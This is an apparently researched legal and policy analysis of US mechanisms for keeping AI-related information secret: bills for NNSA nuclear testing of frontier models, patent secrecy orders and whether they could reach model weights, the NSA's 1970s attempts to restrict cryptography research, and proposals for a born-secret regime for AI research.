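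Accounts differ slightly on who must take part. Jacobs's office says the bill applies only to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Deseret News reports that developers can also qualify by training a model with an enormous amount of computing. It gives the bill's threshold for advanced AI as 10^26 floating-point operations (basic calculations) "per second", but presumably means the total for a training run, because no existing computer comes close to that speed. If the second route exists, the bill could cover a developer that had invested less than $2 billion but trained a very large model.

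Either way, the bill is aimed at companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told Deseret News that testing these companies would in effect test smaller ones too, because many smaller models are trained on the answers of larger ones. He gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. This argument is weak, because a model trained on another's answers may pick up only part of its knowledge, has usually been trained on plenty of other text, and doesn't inherit the filters on the larger company's servers. Testing Claude would therefore give NNSA rather little information about an open-weight model trained on Claude's answers.

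The bill does not appear to give anyone the power to stop a release. Deseret News reports that Maloy wants the laboratories to test models before public release, but neither the newspaper nor Jacobs's office mentions any power to delay or block a model that does badly. Jacobs described the bill as "common-sense guardrails", but Caprio's description seems closer to what it would do. He said of the testing, "That's not putting guardrails on it", and left the discussion of guardrails for later.

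The tests could still have legal consequences. Once a developer had seen a result showing that its model could produce Restricted Data, it could no longer claim ignorance under the Atomic Energy Act. The government could use the same result to seek an injunction, though it might have to reveal some of the test in court.

### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a stronger bill in September 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, would also set up a seven-year testing program in the Energy Department, but one covering far more than nuclear weapons. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists the "adverse AI incidents" the program would look for, which include loss of control over an AI system, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious harm to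 civil liberties or the labour market. The Department would have to suggest options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, up to nationalization.

Developers would have to take part and, if the Energy Secretary asked, hand over their code, training data and model weights. No one could deploy an advanced system without meeting these obligations, and the fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day. The bill defines "deploy" to include releasing an open-source system, so a developer couldn't avoid the rule by giving the weights away.

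This power to stop a release is limited because it depends on whether the developer cooperates, not on the test result. A company could take part fully, fail badly and publish its weights the next day, so the bill doesn't require the government's approval before release. The Secretary could probably still delay a release somewhat by asking for more material, since the bill sets no deadline for finishing a test.

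The bill also calls for classified testing followed by a formal report to the developer that "clearly identifies" the risks. The Department could do both for most risks, but a report that clearly identified a Restricted Data problem would itself contain secrets. The Department would have to write a vaguer version or send the full report only to people with clearances. The indicator list that NNSA wrote for Anthropic is probably the best existing template for the vaguer version.

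Neither bill appears to have left committee. ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reported in July that the ATOMIC Act was before the House Science, Space and Technology Committee. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee when Hawley introduced it. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first.

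## How do patent secrecy orders work, and could one cover model weights?

The government issues an order under the Invention Secrecy Act after an inventor applies for a patent, so an inventor who receives one knows that her invention is secret, whereas the physicist with the new bomb idea may not know that his idea is.

The government issued secrecy orders in both world wars. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, explains that Congress made the power permanent in 1951, when the United States was about to sign a peace treaty with Japan and the return to peacetime would have ended the secrecy of inventions then under order.

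### From application to order

A patent application must describe the invention well enough for someone with ordinary skill in the field to make and use it. The Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) normally publishes the application 18 months after filing, so the government wants to see it first. Staff screen applications on arrival, including the provisional ones that inventors file to secure an early date, according to USPTO's *Secrecy, Access, National Security, and Foreign Filing*, a chapter of the manual for patent examiners. Robert Stoll, a former Commissioner of Patents, said in a court declaration that only a few dozen of about 10,000 employees do this work, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025).

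The screeners look for subjects on the Patent Security Category Review List, which follows guidance from the defence agencies. The current list is classified, so a developer can't check whether it includes methods of training AI. The 1971 edition, the latest that outsiders can usefully read, includes chemical warfare agents but also solar generators and inflatable boats.

If the Commissioner thinks publishing a private invention "might" harm national security, he must let the defence agencies inspect the application. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*, which contains the Act, names the Secretary of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, whose role has passed to the Energy Department. The president can designate others, and Homeland Security joined in 2003. Everyone who reads the application signs a dated acknowledgment. While the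 review continues, the USPTO withholds publication until at least six months after filing or three months after the referral, whichever is later.

An agency that wants a secrecy order on a private invention must conclude that disclosure "would" be detrimental to national security. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out that this is stricter than the "might" standard for inventions in which the government has a property interest. But the Act does not define "detrimental", and FAS considers it a lower standard than the "damage" that officials must expect before they classify information under the executive order. The Act also requires only the agency's opinion, not a description of the harm. The Commissioner must issue the order once notified by the agency.

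### What an order forbids

USPTO's *Secrecy Orders* describes three types, which differ mainly in whom the owner may tell:

- An export-control order (Type I) covers unclassified technology with a military or space use. The owner may disclose it in ways that do not break export law, and may apply for patents in 18 countries that have security agreements with the United States.
- A classified order (Type II) covers information that is or could be classified, if the owner already has a security agreement with the Defense Department. The owner must handle it like any other classified material.
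- A general order (Type III) covers the remaining cases, including all orders requested by agencies outside the Defense Department. The owner may tell nobody without the Commissioner's written consent, though USPTO often attaches a permit that relaxes this.

The general order covers private inventions, which ordinary classification does not. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Secrecy Order Program in the United States Patent & Trademark Office* (1991) explains that agencies use it for information that is sensitive enough to classify but in which the government has no known property interest. Export-control orders are much less restrictive. They allow "legitimate business purposes", including selling products and professional scientific research, as long as the owner gets any required export licence.

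All three types cover the invention itself, in any form, as well as the papers at the patent office. Unless the order permits it, the owner may not tell anyone who did not already know about the invention, including the owner's own employees. If the owner has already told an American in the United States, the owner must warn that person about the order. If the owner has told a foreigner, the owner must report the disclosure to USPTO without telling the foreigner about the order.

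Meanwhile, the USPTO deletes the application from its image system, converts it to paper and gives it to an examiner with a security clearance. The examiner judges it like any other application. If the examiner finds that it deserves a patent, the USPTO withholds the patent until the government lifts the order.

Anyone who knows of an order and wilfully publishes or discloses the invention faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The prosecutor does not have to prove anything about the expected harm, though she would in a prosecution for communicating Restricted Data. The Commissioner may also declare the invention abandoned, in which case the owner loses the patent and any claim against the government based on the invention. Unlike the Atomic Energy Act, the chapter has no section on injunctions, though a court might find the power to issue one elsewhere.

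An inventor can't avoid a secrecy order by going to a foreign patent office first. For an invention made in the United States, she needs a licence to file abroad unless six months have passed since she filed at home and she has received no order. Her American application automatically counts as a request for that licence. If she files abroad without one, she can lose her American patent, and a wilful violation carries the same criminal penalty as breaking a secrecy order.

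### Renewal and appeal

An order lasts a year, and the Commissioner must renew it if the requesting agency decides that the national interest still requires secrecy. The Act sets no limit on renewals. Orders issued during a war or a declared national emergency last until some months after the war or emergency ends. Read literally, the emergency clause could make most orders indefinite, because at least one declared emergency has been in force since 1979. But a 1976 law requires presidents to name the emergency powers they intend to use, and USPTO describes its orders as annual.

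The owner can petition the Commissioner to lift an order. USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) explains that the office forwards the petition to the defence agency for decision, so in effect the agency that wanted the order reviews its own judgment. If the petition is denied, the owner has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Sometimes the owner can get an order lifted by deleting the sensitive passages, provided the application still explains how to make and use the invention.

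More than 6,000 secrecy orders are in force, but the USPTO expects only about five petitions a year to rescind an order and about 20 to modify one or disclose an invention. Many of the owners are presumably defence contractors who expected secrecy and have no reason to object. Others may see little point in petitioning because, as Nestor observes, an applicant may not know why the government chose the invention.

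A private owner's best argument would probably be that the order is a prior restraint. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought orders on private inventors might be particularly vulnerable to this argument, but knew of no case in which anyone had raised it in court. Nestor attributes the lack of challenges partly to the small number of private inventors affected.

### How many orders there are

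At the end of fiscal year 2017, 5,784 secrecy orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which obtains the figures from the USPTO. The office had imposed 132 new orders that year and rescinded 28. Of the new orders, 39 were "John Doe" orders, which apply to private inventors in whose work the government has no property interest. In fiscal 2018 the total barely changed, at 5,792, but 43 of the 85 new orders were John Doe orders. The figures for the following years come from the Federation's *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

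| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Rescinded | New, on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

In the talk *Your patent sucks*, Hansen (2026), a practising patent attorney, puts the total number of secrecy orders at 6,543 and counts 18 new orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025.

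The armed services account for most of the jump in 2024. The Navy requested 168 of the new orders, up from 55 the year before, and the Air Force requested 113, up from 43. The Energy Department requested one. The count of zero for private inventors that year is a little odd, because 102 of the new orders were general orders, which the 1991 account associates with inventions in which the government has no known property interest. Either the agencies now use general orders more widely or USPTO has changed how it counts private inventors.

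Secrecy orders were rare even in 2024, when roughly one in 1,700 applications received one. IPWatchdog reports that the USPTO receives about 600,000 applications a year and that about 50 end in a secrecy order. The figure of 50 fits 2020 but is far too low for 2024. Hansen has never had a client receive an order in more than 25 years of practice.

The government also rarely lifts secrecy orders. During fiscal 2024, it rescinded roughly one in 150 of the 6,155 in force at the start of the year. An invention may have lost its commercial value by the time its owner is free to sell it. When the Federation of American Scientists asked whether any of the inventions released in 2018 had since received a patent, USPTO had no record of one.

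### Compensation

The owner of an invention under a secrecy order can claim compensation for the damage the order causes and for any government use of the invention. Under section 183 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code, the owner can apply to the agency that requested the order once USPTO has given notice that it would otherwise allow the patent. The agency may settle the claim. If the two sides can't agree, it may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the owner can sue for the rest. For example, if an agency valued the loss at $1 million, it could pay at most $750,000, and the owner could sue for the other $250,000, or for more by arguing that the real loss was larger. An owner who made no claim at that stage can still sue after the patent issues.

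Otto Halpern, a physicist who had invented a way to hide objects from radar, brought an important early suit. A trial judge dismissed it because hearing the claim would have involved the secret itself. In 1958 an appeals court revived the case, *Halpern v. United States*, and held that a judge could hear such a claim in private if doing so posed no serious risk to the secret. Without such hearings, the right to sue would have been worth little to anyone whose invention was still secret. The court also found in the Act a "strong concern that inventors be encouraged" to make military inventions and submit them to the government.

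Losses were still hard to prove in court. One reason, according to Hansen, is that an inventor whose product never reached the market has little evidence of what it would have earned. By 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations had concluded that the right to compensation "appears more illusory than real". In 1982 the Claims Court rejected a claim by the inventor James Constant, essentially because his losses were too speculative. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the Air Force for compensation in 2014. A judge dismissed part of their case in 2015, and they settled that December for $63,000, according to FAS.

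An AI developer under a secrecy order could have trouble claiming compensation. American courts have struck down some machine-learning patents as abstract ideas, and an examiner who rejected an application on that ground would not give notice that it was otherwise ready for a patent. Without that notice, the developer could have no right to compensation under section 183. A large company could use its sales figures to prove a loss, but the loss might be small if it could keep selling access to its model.

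### The Atomic Energy Act's own patent rules

Section 2181 of the U.S. Code, the rule that Brueckner had to fight, bars patents on inventions useful solely in an atomic weapon. An invention with other uses can still get a patent, but the patent gives no rights over its use in such weapons. The owner of a patented alloy, for example, could charge an aircraft maker for using it but could not charge for its use in a warhead.

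Under the same section, anyone who makes an invention or discovery useful in producing or using special nuclear material or atomic energy must report it in full to the Energy Department, even if they do not want a patent. The report is due within 180 days after the person first finds, or has reason to believe, that the invention or discovery is useful in that way. An inventor who files a patent application within that time does not have to send a report, because the Department has access to such applications. The Department generally has to keep both reports and applications confidential.

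This access does not let the Department block patents on its own. According to the 1991 account of the programme, it must still recommend a secrecy order to USPTO if it wants to withhold publication. But Restricted Data remains secret even without an order, and USPTO warns applicants that the Atomic Energy Act still binds them after a secrecy order ends.

The reporting duty could apply to some work done with AI. If a company's model found a cheaper way to enrich uranium and an engineer there recognized it, the company should probably report the discovery even if it never intended to patent it. The company might argue that no "person" had made the discovery, but that argument would be risky once the engineer had understood it.

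The reporting requirement fits model weights less naturally. A general-purpose model is useful in nuclear engineering, but so is a spreadsheet program, and Congress is very unlikely to have wanted a report on every tool that reactor engineers use. A model trained specifically to run an enrichment plant fits much better. Even then, the section only requires a report and does not forbid the company to publish the weights. To stop publication, the government would need a secrecy order, the rules on Restricted Data or some other law.

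### No patent application, no order

For most AI work, a developer can avoid the patent secrecy system by not applying for a patent. Locke (2019), an intellectual property lawyer, notes that only inventors who want American patent protection have to disclose their inventions.

AI companies already have commercial reasons not to seek patents. A patent requires them to explain their method to competitors, who could then use it on private computers, where infringement would be hard to detect. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes trade secrecy as the default protection for algorithms and source code. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that copyright probably does not protect weights in most cases, because a largely automatic process chooses the numbers. A company with a closed model therefore has good reason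 to keep its weights secret, while a company that gives its weights away has less need for exclusive rights in them.

If a developer does apply for a patent, the application will probably not contain the weights. The developer can explain the invention by describing the model's structure, the kind of data it used and the training steps. A list of seventy billion weights would not help a reader understand any of these. The defence agencies would therefore review a description of a method, and might never see the model or test it with questions about nuclear weapons.

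Under USPTO rules, defence agencies do not see applications on inventions made outside the United States. If an American company's London laboratory devised a training method, the company could apply for an American patent without this review, although Britain has its own patent secrecy law. A developer can also publish before filing, since American law generally gives inventors a year after their own publication to apply. Nestor argues that changes in force since 2013 have made secrecy orders less effective by widening the exceptions for early disclosure.

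Software and mathematics are not exempt from the Act, and the government applied it to cryptography inventions in 1978. But the Act does not cover weights that nobody has put into a patent application. *Administration of the Invention Secrecy Act in the Patent and Trademark Office* (1991) makes the same distinction for technical data in general, leaving publications, manuals and software to export-control law. Congress could pass a new law that does not depend on a patent application, but no agency can remove that requirement from the current Act.

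### A laboratory under an order

Suppose a laboratory called Birch invents a training method that produces equally good models with a tenth of the usual computing. It applies for a patent in March. In August, at the request of the National Security Agency, the Commissioner issues a general order without a permit. By then forty Birch employees understand the method, and the company has used it to train a model whose weights it holds on its own servers.

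Birch may continue to use the method. Sections 181 and 186 of the Act provide for keeping the invention secret and punish disclosure, and neither mentions private use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which cites the Act as a precedent for restricting AI research, states that the government can prohibit inventors from "even using" their inventions, but the Act's text does not support this. The order would still hinder Birch, who could not explain the method to a new engineer or to a cloud provider's staff without permission.

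Birch may not publish a paper on the method, release its training code or describe the method in a system card. It needs consent to apply for a patent abroad. If one of the forty employees had discussed the method with outside researchers in June, Birch would have to follow separate rules for the American and foreign researchers.

Whether Birch may publish the weights is much less certain. The offence is disclosing "the invention, or material information with respect thereto". A weights file contains the result of training, usually without a record of the steps. If an expert could not work out the method from the file, Birch could reasonably argue that it had disclosed nothing secret. The government might answer that the weights are material information because they let an expert test theories about how Birch made them. That argument would be stronger if the method left a recognizable pattern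 in them.

The result would probably change if Birch had invented a new structure for the model instead of a new way to train it. People who download the weights must know how the layers fit together to run the model, so Birch could hardly release a usable copy without disclosing the invention. The wording of the application also matters. Patent lawyers often claim a product along with the method of making it. If Birch's lawyers had claimed the trained model, the government could argue that the model was part of the invention and that releasing its weights would disclose it.

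Selling access through an API looks safer, since customers receive only the model's answers. Birch should still be careful with its advertising. If it said the model had cost a tenth as much as its rivals' models, it would reveal that such a method exists, and an agency might consider that material information.

An export-control order would restrict Birch less. Birch could explain the method to American customers and colleagues for business purposes, but not post the explanation on a public website, where foreigners would read it. This type of order applies only if the method is subject to export controls, so the Commerce Department's decisions about AI technology could affect what the patent office keeps secret.

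Withdrawing the application might not free Birch from the secrecy order, because the Act has no provision that ends an order when the applicant withdraws. The criminal penalty applies only while the government is withholding a patent, so Birch could argue that it no longer applies once the company stops seeking one. But an employee who relied on that argument to publish the method would risk prosecution.

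The order also would not stop another laboratory from publishing the same method if it found the method independently and did not know of the order. If it did publish, Birch could petition to have the order removed as futile. Losing the patent would not be much of a threat to Birch either, if it could have relied on trade secrecy from the start.

The order also would not cover information the model learned in training. If Birch's model could explain how to design a nuclear weapon, it would have learned this from its training text, which is not part of the invention that Birch described to the patent office. Birch could train a second model on the same text with an older, more expensive method, and the order would not prevent Birch from publishing those weights. The Atomic Energy Act might, but the government would then face the difficulties of showing that weights incorporate Restricted Data.

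### Orders on AI inventions

There is no public report of a secrecy order on an AI invention, but this is only weak evidence that none exists, because the published statistics break orders down by agency and type, not by technology. Some of the Navy's 168 new orders in 2024 might cover software for guiding drones. Such an order would be a fairly ordinary use of the Act and would not show that officials were prepared to use it on a general-purpose model.

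The Act may also be a poor fit for restricting advanced AI because some of the reasons people give for doing so concern economic competition more than military secrets. In April 2012, the USPTO asked for public comments on whether to withhold patents whose publication would harm the country's economic security, according to FAS. This suggests the office did not think the existing test covered purely economic harm.

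*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the Act among the precedents worth studying for protecting "algorithmic secrets", such as techniques for training powerful models with fewer resources. Birch's method is such a secret, and the Act suits it better than it suits a file of weights. But the paper also notes that companies increasingly leave these insights unpublished for commercial reasons, and a company that will not publish a technique is unlikely to describe it in a patent application.

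## What happened when the government tried to keep cryptography research secret?

The nearest precedent for a secrecy order on an AI method dates from 1978, when the Patent Office issued two orders on inventions in cryptography, the making of codes and ciphers. Cryptography is mathematics that people run as software or build into machines, and by the 1970s universities and companies were producing much of the new work. The National Security Agency (NSA) had reasons to care about this work because the agency protects the government's communications and intercepts foreign ones, and a foreign embassy could use the same cipher as an American bank.

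In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published principles that underlie modern cryptography. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports in *Stanford* magazine that the NSA acknowledged the two had worked without classified material but still regarded their technique as classified. The agency was in effect applying the born-secret idea to mathematics, without a statute that authorized it. A year later three MIT researchers offered to send a report on RSA, another new cipher, to anyone who mailed them a stamped envelope, and they received 7,000 requests.

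In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, warned an engineering society that publishing cryptography research could break the arms-export laws. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own. Hellman, a Stanford professor, asked the university's lawyer, who thought that neither the executive order on classification nor the Atomic Energy Act prevented publication, and that an export prosecution might not survive a First Amendment challenge. The lawyer added that the university would defend Hellman in court, but "we can't go to jail for you". Because Stanford could defend a professor more easily than a student, Hellman presented papers for two of his students at a symposium that October while they stood on stage. The government took no action in response.

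### Two secrecy orders

That same month, two groups of inventors applied for patents on cipher devices. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had designed one to protect computers from intruders, with help from a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant. On April 21, 1978, he received a secrecy order that NSA had requested, as did one of his graduate students and the foundation that handled the university's patents. According to testimony in a House Committee on Government Operations report, they could discuss the invention only with agents of the government, and the Patent Office didn't tell them why, when the order would end or how to appeal.

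Davida could hardly have obeyed the secrecy order. He first heard of it by telephone, while students who were waiting to see him listened. The department's secretary might have sent his technical report to anyone who asked, and he had put some of the material in a grant proposal. He had to report the names of people who had received the material, and he worried that he would have to prove he was not the source of a leak.

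The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, wrote to NSF's director for help. Before the director could answer, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* printed the story and newspapers across the country picked it up. On June 15, eight weeks after the order, Davida received a one-paragraph notice lifting it. Vice Admiral Bobby Inman, NSA's director, called the order a bureaucratic error, since the material had already appeared in print. But he thought the complaints about academic freedom were unfair. He said that an inventor who wants a patent wants to profit from the idea, and that there would have been no secrecy order if Davida had published in a journal. Davida answered that the university would have received most of the profit and could have spent it on research.

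At about the same time as Davida's order, NSA obtained another on a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. Its inventors, Carl Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller, planned to sell it. A reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021) quotes an internal NSA history of the episode. The agency's research and communications-security directorates did not think the scrambler should be secret, and one senior official, Howard Rosenblum, argued that so many similar systems were already public that it was too late "to close the door". The operations directorate considered the device dangerous. Inman made the decision himself, choosing to "err on the side of national security".

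Nicolai accused NSA of a plan "to limit the privacy of the American people". The Patent Office lifted the order on October 11, after less than six months, and granted the patent in February 1980. Inman told Congress that he had heard from the inventors' lawyer and their publicity agent on the same day. He admitted that the order had probably helped sales, because customers could infer that a scrambler NSA wanted to restrict must be good.

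Both orders ended after public protest, without any ruling on whether they were justified. Only three appeals against secrecy orders reached the Commerce Department between 1958 and 1980, and these also ended without a ruling because the Patent Office lifted each order before the Secretary decided.

### Inman's case for a law

In October 1978 Inman told *Science*, in the first press interview by any NSA director, that the government had no power to classify private cryptography except under the patent and export laws. The magazine reported that he wanted authority like that of the Atomic Energy Commission. Corrigan-Gibbs found that he had also tried to have a bill drafted, modeled on the Atomic Energy Act. An internal NSA history calls the proposal "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's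 control in general.

Inman gave his reasons in a speech in January 1979. He said academics might rediscover and publish the methods that NSA used to break foreign ciphers, and foreign governments would then switch to better ciphers. Academics might also publish principles that the United States used in its own cipher machines. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), a study for the National Academies, explains that the second danger worried the agency so much because one published idea could shorten the life of a great deal of equipment. Some machines still in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and NSA was designing others to last until 2030.

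The controls Inman described in the speech were much milder than the Atomic Energy Act's born-secret rule. They would cover only a "central core" of information likely to have a discernible effect on national security. The government would have to prove its case, perhaps before a special court, and compensate anyone who lost money.

Outsiders could not test Inman's claim of harm. He told a House subcommittee in March 1980 that there were documented cases in which the country had lost vital information because of publication, but he could not describe them in public. Hellman accepted that NSA would lose some intelligence if good ciphers were public, but thought the loss would be small. He argued that only poorer countries still lacked secure equipment and that they were catching up. He also cited an estimate by David Kahn, a historian of codes, that NSA could break only 4 percent of the traffic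 it intercepted. This is weak evidence, because Kahn was an outsider guessing at one of the agency's best-kept secrets. Hellman argued more convincingly that the United States had the most to lose from weak ciphers because it was the most computerized country in the world.

Davida objected to the idea of restricting applications while leaving theory free. He said the two often differed little in computer science, because a microprocessor let people turn an abstract procedure into a working cipher machine almost overnight. Inman conceded at the same hearing that policing ideas would be "extraordinarily difficult" and would work only if the researchers agreed to it.

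The Justice Department had already considered the comparison with atomic energy in a May 1978 opinion. Its Office of Legal Counsel called the Atomic Energy Act perhaps the closest analogy to controls on cryptography, but noted that nobody appeared to have challenged the Act's information controls under the First Amendment. The office concluded that the arms-export rules were unconstitutional where they restrained private researchers from disclosing their ideas, though a review before publication might be lawful with precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. Inman disagreed with the opinion and told the subcommittee that people hire lawyers to support positions they have already taken.

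### The Public Cryptography Study Group

With no prospect of a law, NSA sought an agreement. The American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF funding, and the group first met in March 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and NSA's general counsel. Baum chaired the group, and Davida was a member.

Because the evidence was secret, NSA's lawyer asked the others to accept without proof that published cryptography could sometimes endanger national security. They agreed provisionally, and in May voted 7 to 1 to consider some form of prior restraint. None of them sought a security clearance for the work. They later rejected a compulsory system, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was needed.

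In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial. As Wallerstein describes it, an author sent a paper to NSA at the same time as to a journal. NSA promptly returned the paper with any requests for changes, deletions or delays, and explained them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by a committee of five, two chosen by NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal had to take part or accept the result. Only Davida dissented, partly because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

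The promise of an explanation mattered to authors. Before the group existed, Cipher Deavours, a mathematician in New Jersey, had sent NSA a 100-page paper on how the Poles broke the German Enigma cipher before the Second World War. About three months later an official asked him not to publish it because "it would hurt us". Deavours was willing to hold it back but wanted "a decent reason".

By 1982 NSA had handled about 46 papers under the new procedure. It raised concerns about two, and both were settled to everyone's satisfaction. The whole field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so this was a respectable level of cooperation. It is less clear whether the review kept anything important secret, because an author whose result NSA would strongly oppose publishing had the most reason not to submit it. NSA also worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one with a radical breakthrough, might become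 public while the agency and the journal were both reviewing it.

There doesn't seem to be a public count of papers for later years. The review lasted about a decade, and Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" because the uses for cryptography grew so rapidly. Presumably the growing number of commercial authors had little reason to wait for NSA.

The government had more control over researchers who wanted its money. In August 1980 NSF told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA, that it would not fund parts of his proposal. The next day Inman called to say that NSA wanted to fund the work itself. Adleman refused because he feared that NSA would classify it. NSF gave him the grant that December, on condition that he let it review any potentially classifiable results and delay their publication for up to 60 days. MIT objected to the same wording in a grant for Ronald Rivest, another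 co-inventor, and negotiated a different version.

However, reviewing proposals did not let NSA foresee what the research would produce. It had earlier approved the NSF grant that Rivest used to develop RSA. According to the internal history, the agency "did not spot the threat" because his proposal was worded so generally.

### What the House committee found

In December 1980, the House Committee on Government Operations reported finding no "shred of evidence" that private ideas in cryptography were born classified, and no law, policy or regulation behind NSA's claims of authority over the research. It warned that if Congress waited, regulations or agreements might give cryptography that status anyway. It thought attempts to restrict the field raised "enormous questions of constitutional validity".

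The committee did not accept Inman's explanation of the Davida order, because the Invention Secrecy Act makes the head of the agency responsible. It recommended that NSA's director decide on each request personally. It also thought the Patent Office deferred too much to NSA. It read the Act to mean that if one agency has a property interest in an invention, only that agency may ask for a secrecy order. NSF had paid for Davida's research, so under that reading NSA should perhaps never have seen his application. But the committee admitted that nobody had settled whether the rights an agency gets through a grant or contract count as a property interest.

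Its findings on secrecy orders in general were harsher. Congress had never explained why inventions should be secret in peacetime, and the system burdened private inventors most, because they had to choose between publishing without a patent and risking an order. They were a small minority of those affected, since 200 of the 243 orders the Patent Office issued in fiscal 1979 were on applications that already had classification markings.

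The committee also noticed that officials took inconsistent positions. The Patent Office held that a secrecy order stayed in force even if the inventor abandoned the application. But when inventors asked for compensation, the defence agencies held that an invention had no recognizable value until the Patent Office had found it patentable.

By 1980 NSA had largely stopped using secrecy orders. It had only seven in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old. The committee welcomed this and the agency's talks with academics, but it was uneasy that the study group had accepted the danger without proof. The committee also complained that the group's public members had not received the Justice Department's opinion, and it asked the department to check whether NSA's mandate covered the review of private papers.

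### How well the comparison fits AI weights

AI research, like cryptography, mixes private invention, commercial use and military value. Officials also have the same trouble explaining their objections. The nuclear agency NNSA can't fully explain to a developer why the developer's model failed, much as NSA would not tell Deavours what harm his paper would do.

The most important difference is that a cipher is an idea people can explain in a talk, while a model's weights are far too numerous to pass on that way. A mathematician who hears about a cipher at a lecture can write it on a blackboard the next day. Hellman told Corrigan-Gibbs that authors who could not publish would just "give 100 talks" first. Someone who wants 70 billion weights must copy the file or pay to train a similar model, so unreleased weights are easier to keep secret than Davida's device was. Training methods are much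 more like cryptography, since an engineer can remember them and use them in a new job.

Weights are also easier to control because they are expensive to produce. Davida had a grant and a graduate student, and three people invented the scrambler. A frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, requires large data centres and a great deal of money. The ATOMIC Act's sponsors could therefore aim their bill at a handful of large companies. Cryptography was also a small field, with only a few dozen researchers in 1982, but a good mathematician could enter it for almost nothing.

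This advantage may not last. NSA's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* explains that serious cryptology once needed resources that only governments could assemble. It traces the modern public field to work that Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories published in 1948. Training may become cheaper too. And the cost of training limits who can produce a frontier model, but not who can use published weights.

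Wallerstein thought that voluntary review suited cryptography because the field was small, NSA understood the subject, and few papers caused problems. Testing frontier models for nuclear knowledge has the first two advantages, since there are few developers and NNSA has the weapons laboratories' experts, but outsiders can't tell how many models would cause problems. Review could also delay models more than it delayed papers. A cryptographer could send a paper to NSA and a journal on the same day, and the journal would take a while to review it anyway. Developers can publish weights as soon as they finish them, whereas NNSA's first pilot with Anthropic was due to last about ten months.

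Inman later said the damage had been smaller than he feared because foreign governments and others were slow to adopt the new ciphers. He had also come to worry about weak security in private computer systems, and said he would now ask how quickly researchers could make good ciphers available. His account is fair evidence that officials can overestimate the harm of publication, but it is less reassuring about nuclear knowledge. NSA could expect to lose intelligence gradually and have time to adjust, whereas one successful use of a model to build a weapon could be catastrophic.

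Publishing cryptography research also had a direct benefit, because the same cipher that frustrated NSA protected banks and their customers. A model's knowledge of warhead design offers no such protection, but officials who kept the model's weights secret would also withhold a tool that programmers could use to find and fix security flaws.

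## Would a law that makes AI information secret at creation work?

Inman never got his version of the Atomic Energy Act for cryptography, but Mark and Scher have since worked out what a version for AI would need to survive in court. They pair a licensing system, which would control when a developer may train or release a model, with a classification system, which would stop the research behind such models from spreading. In their analogy, computer chips are the fissile material of AI, and "algorithmic advances are the nuclear science".

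They don't specifically endorse either tool, and they say little about which research would be secret. In one place they describe agencies being able to classify different forms of research, which sounds like ordinary classification extended to private work. In another they describe frontier AI research as born secret. The difference matters because under ordinary classification, an agency would have to find out that a paper exists before it could classify it.

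### Why Congress would have to act

Mark and Scher argue that only Congress could let an agency classify AI research, because the major questions doctrine requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from making power companies shift away from coal. Two years later, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, the Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to AI licensing as well.

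Among existing laws, the Defense Production Act comes closest to giving the government the power to make AI information secret. President Biden used it in his 2023 order on AI, and nobody challenged that order in court before President Trump revoked it. But the Act exists to secure supplies for national defence, and Mark and Scher consider it a risky basis for keeping a file or a research paper from the public.

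They also worry that federal rulemaking is too slow. An important rule can spend 90 days in White House review, another 30 to 60 in public comment (180 for a complicated rule) and up to 90 more in a second review. An agency that wants to ask ten or more people the same questions needs separate approval, and the steps they list for that take 208 days before a final review of up to 60. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from most of these requirements.

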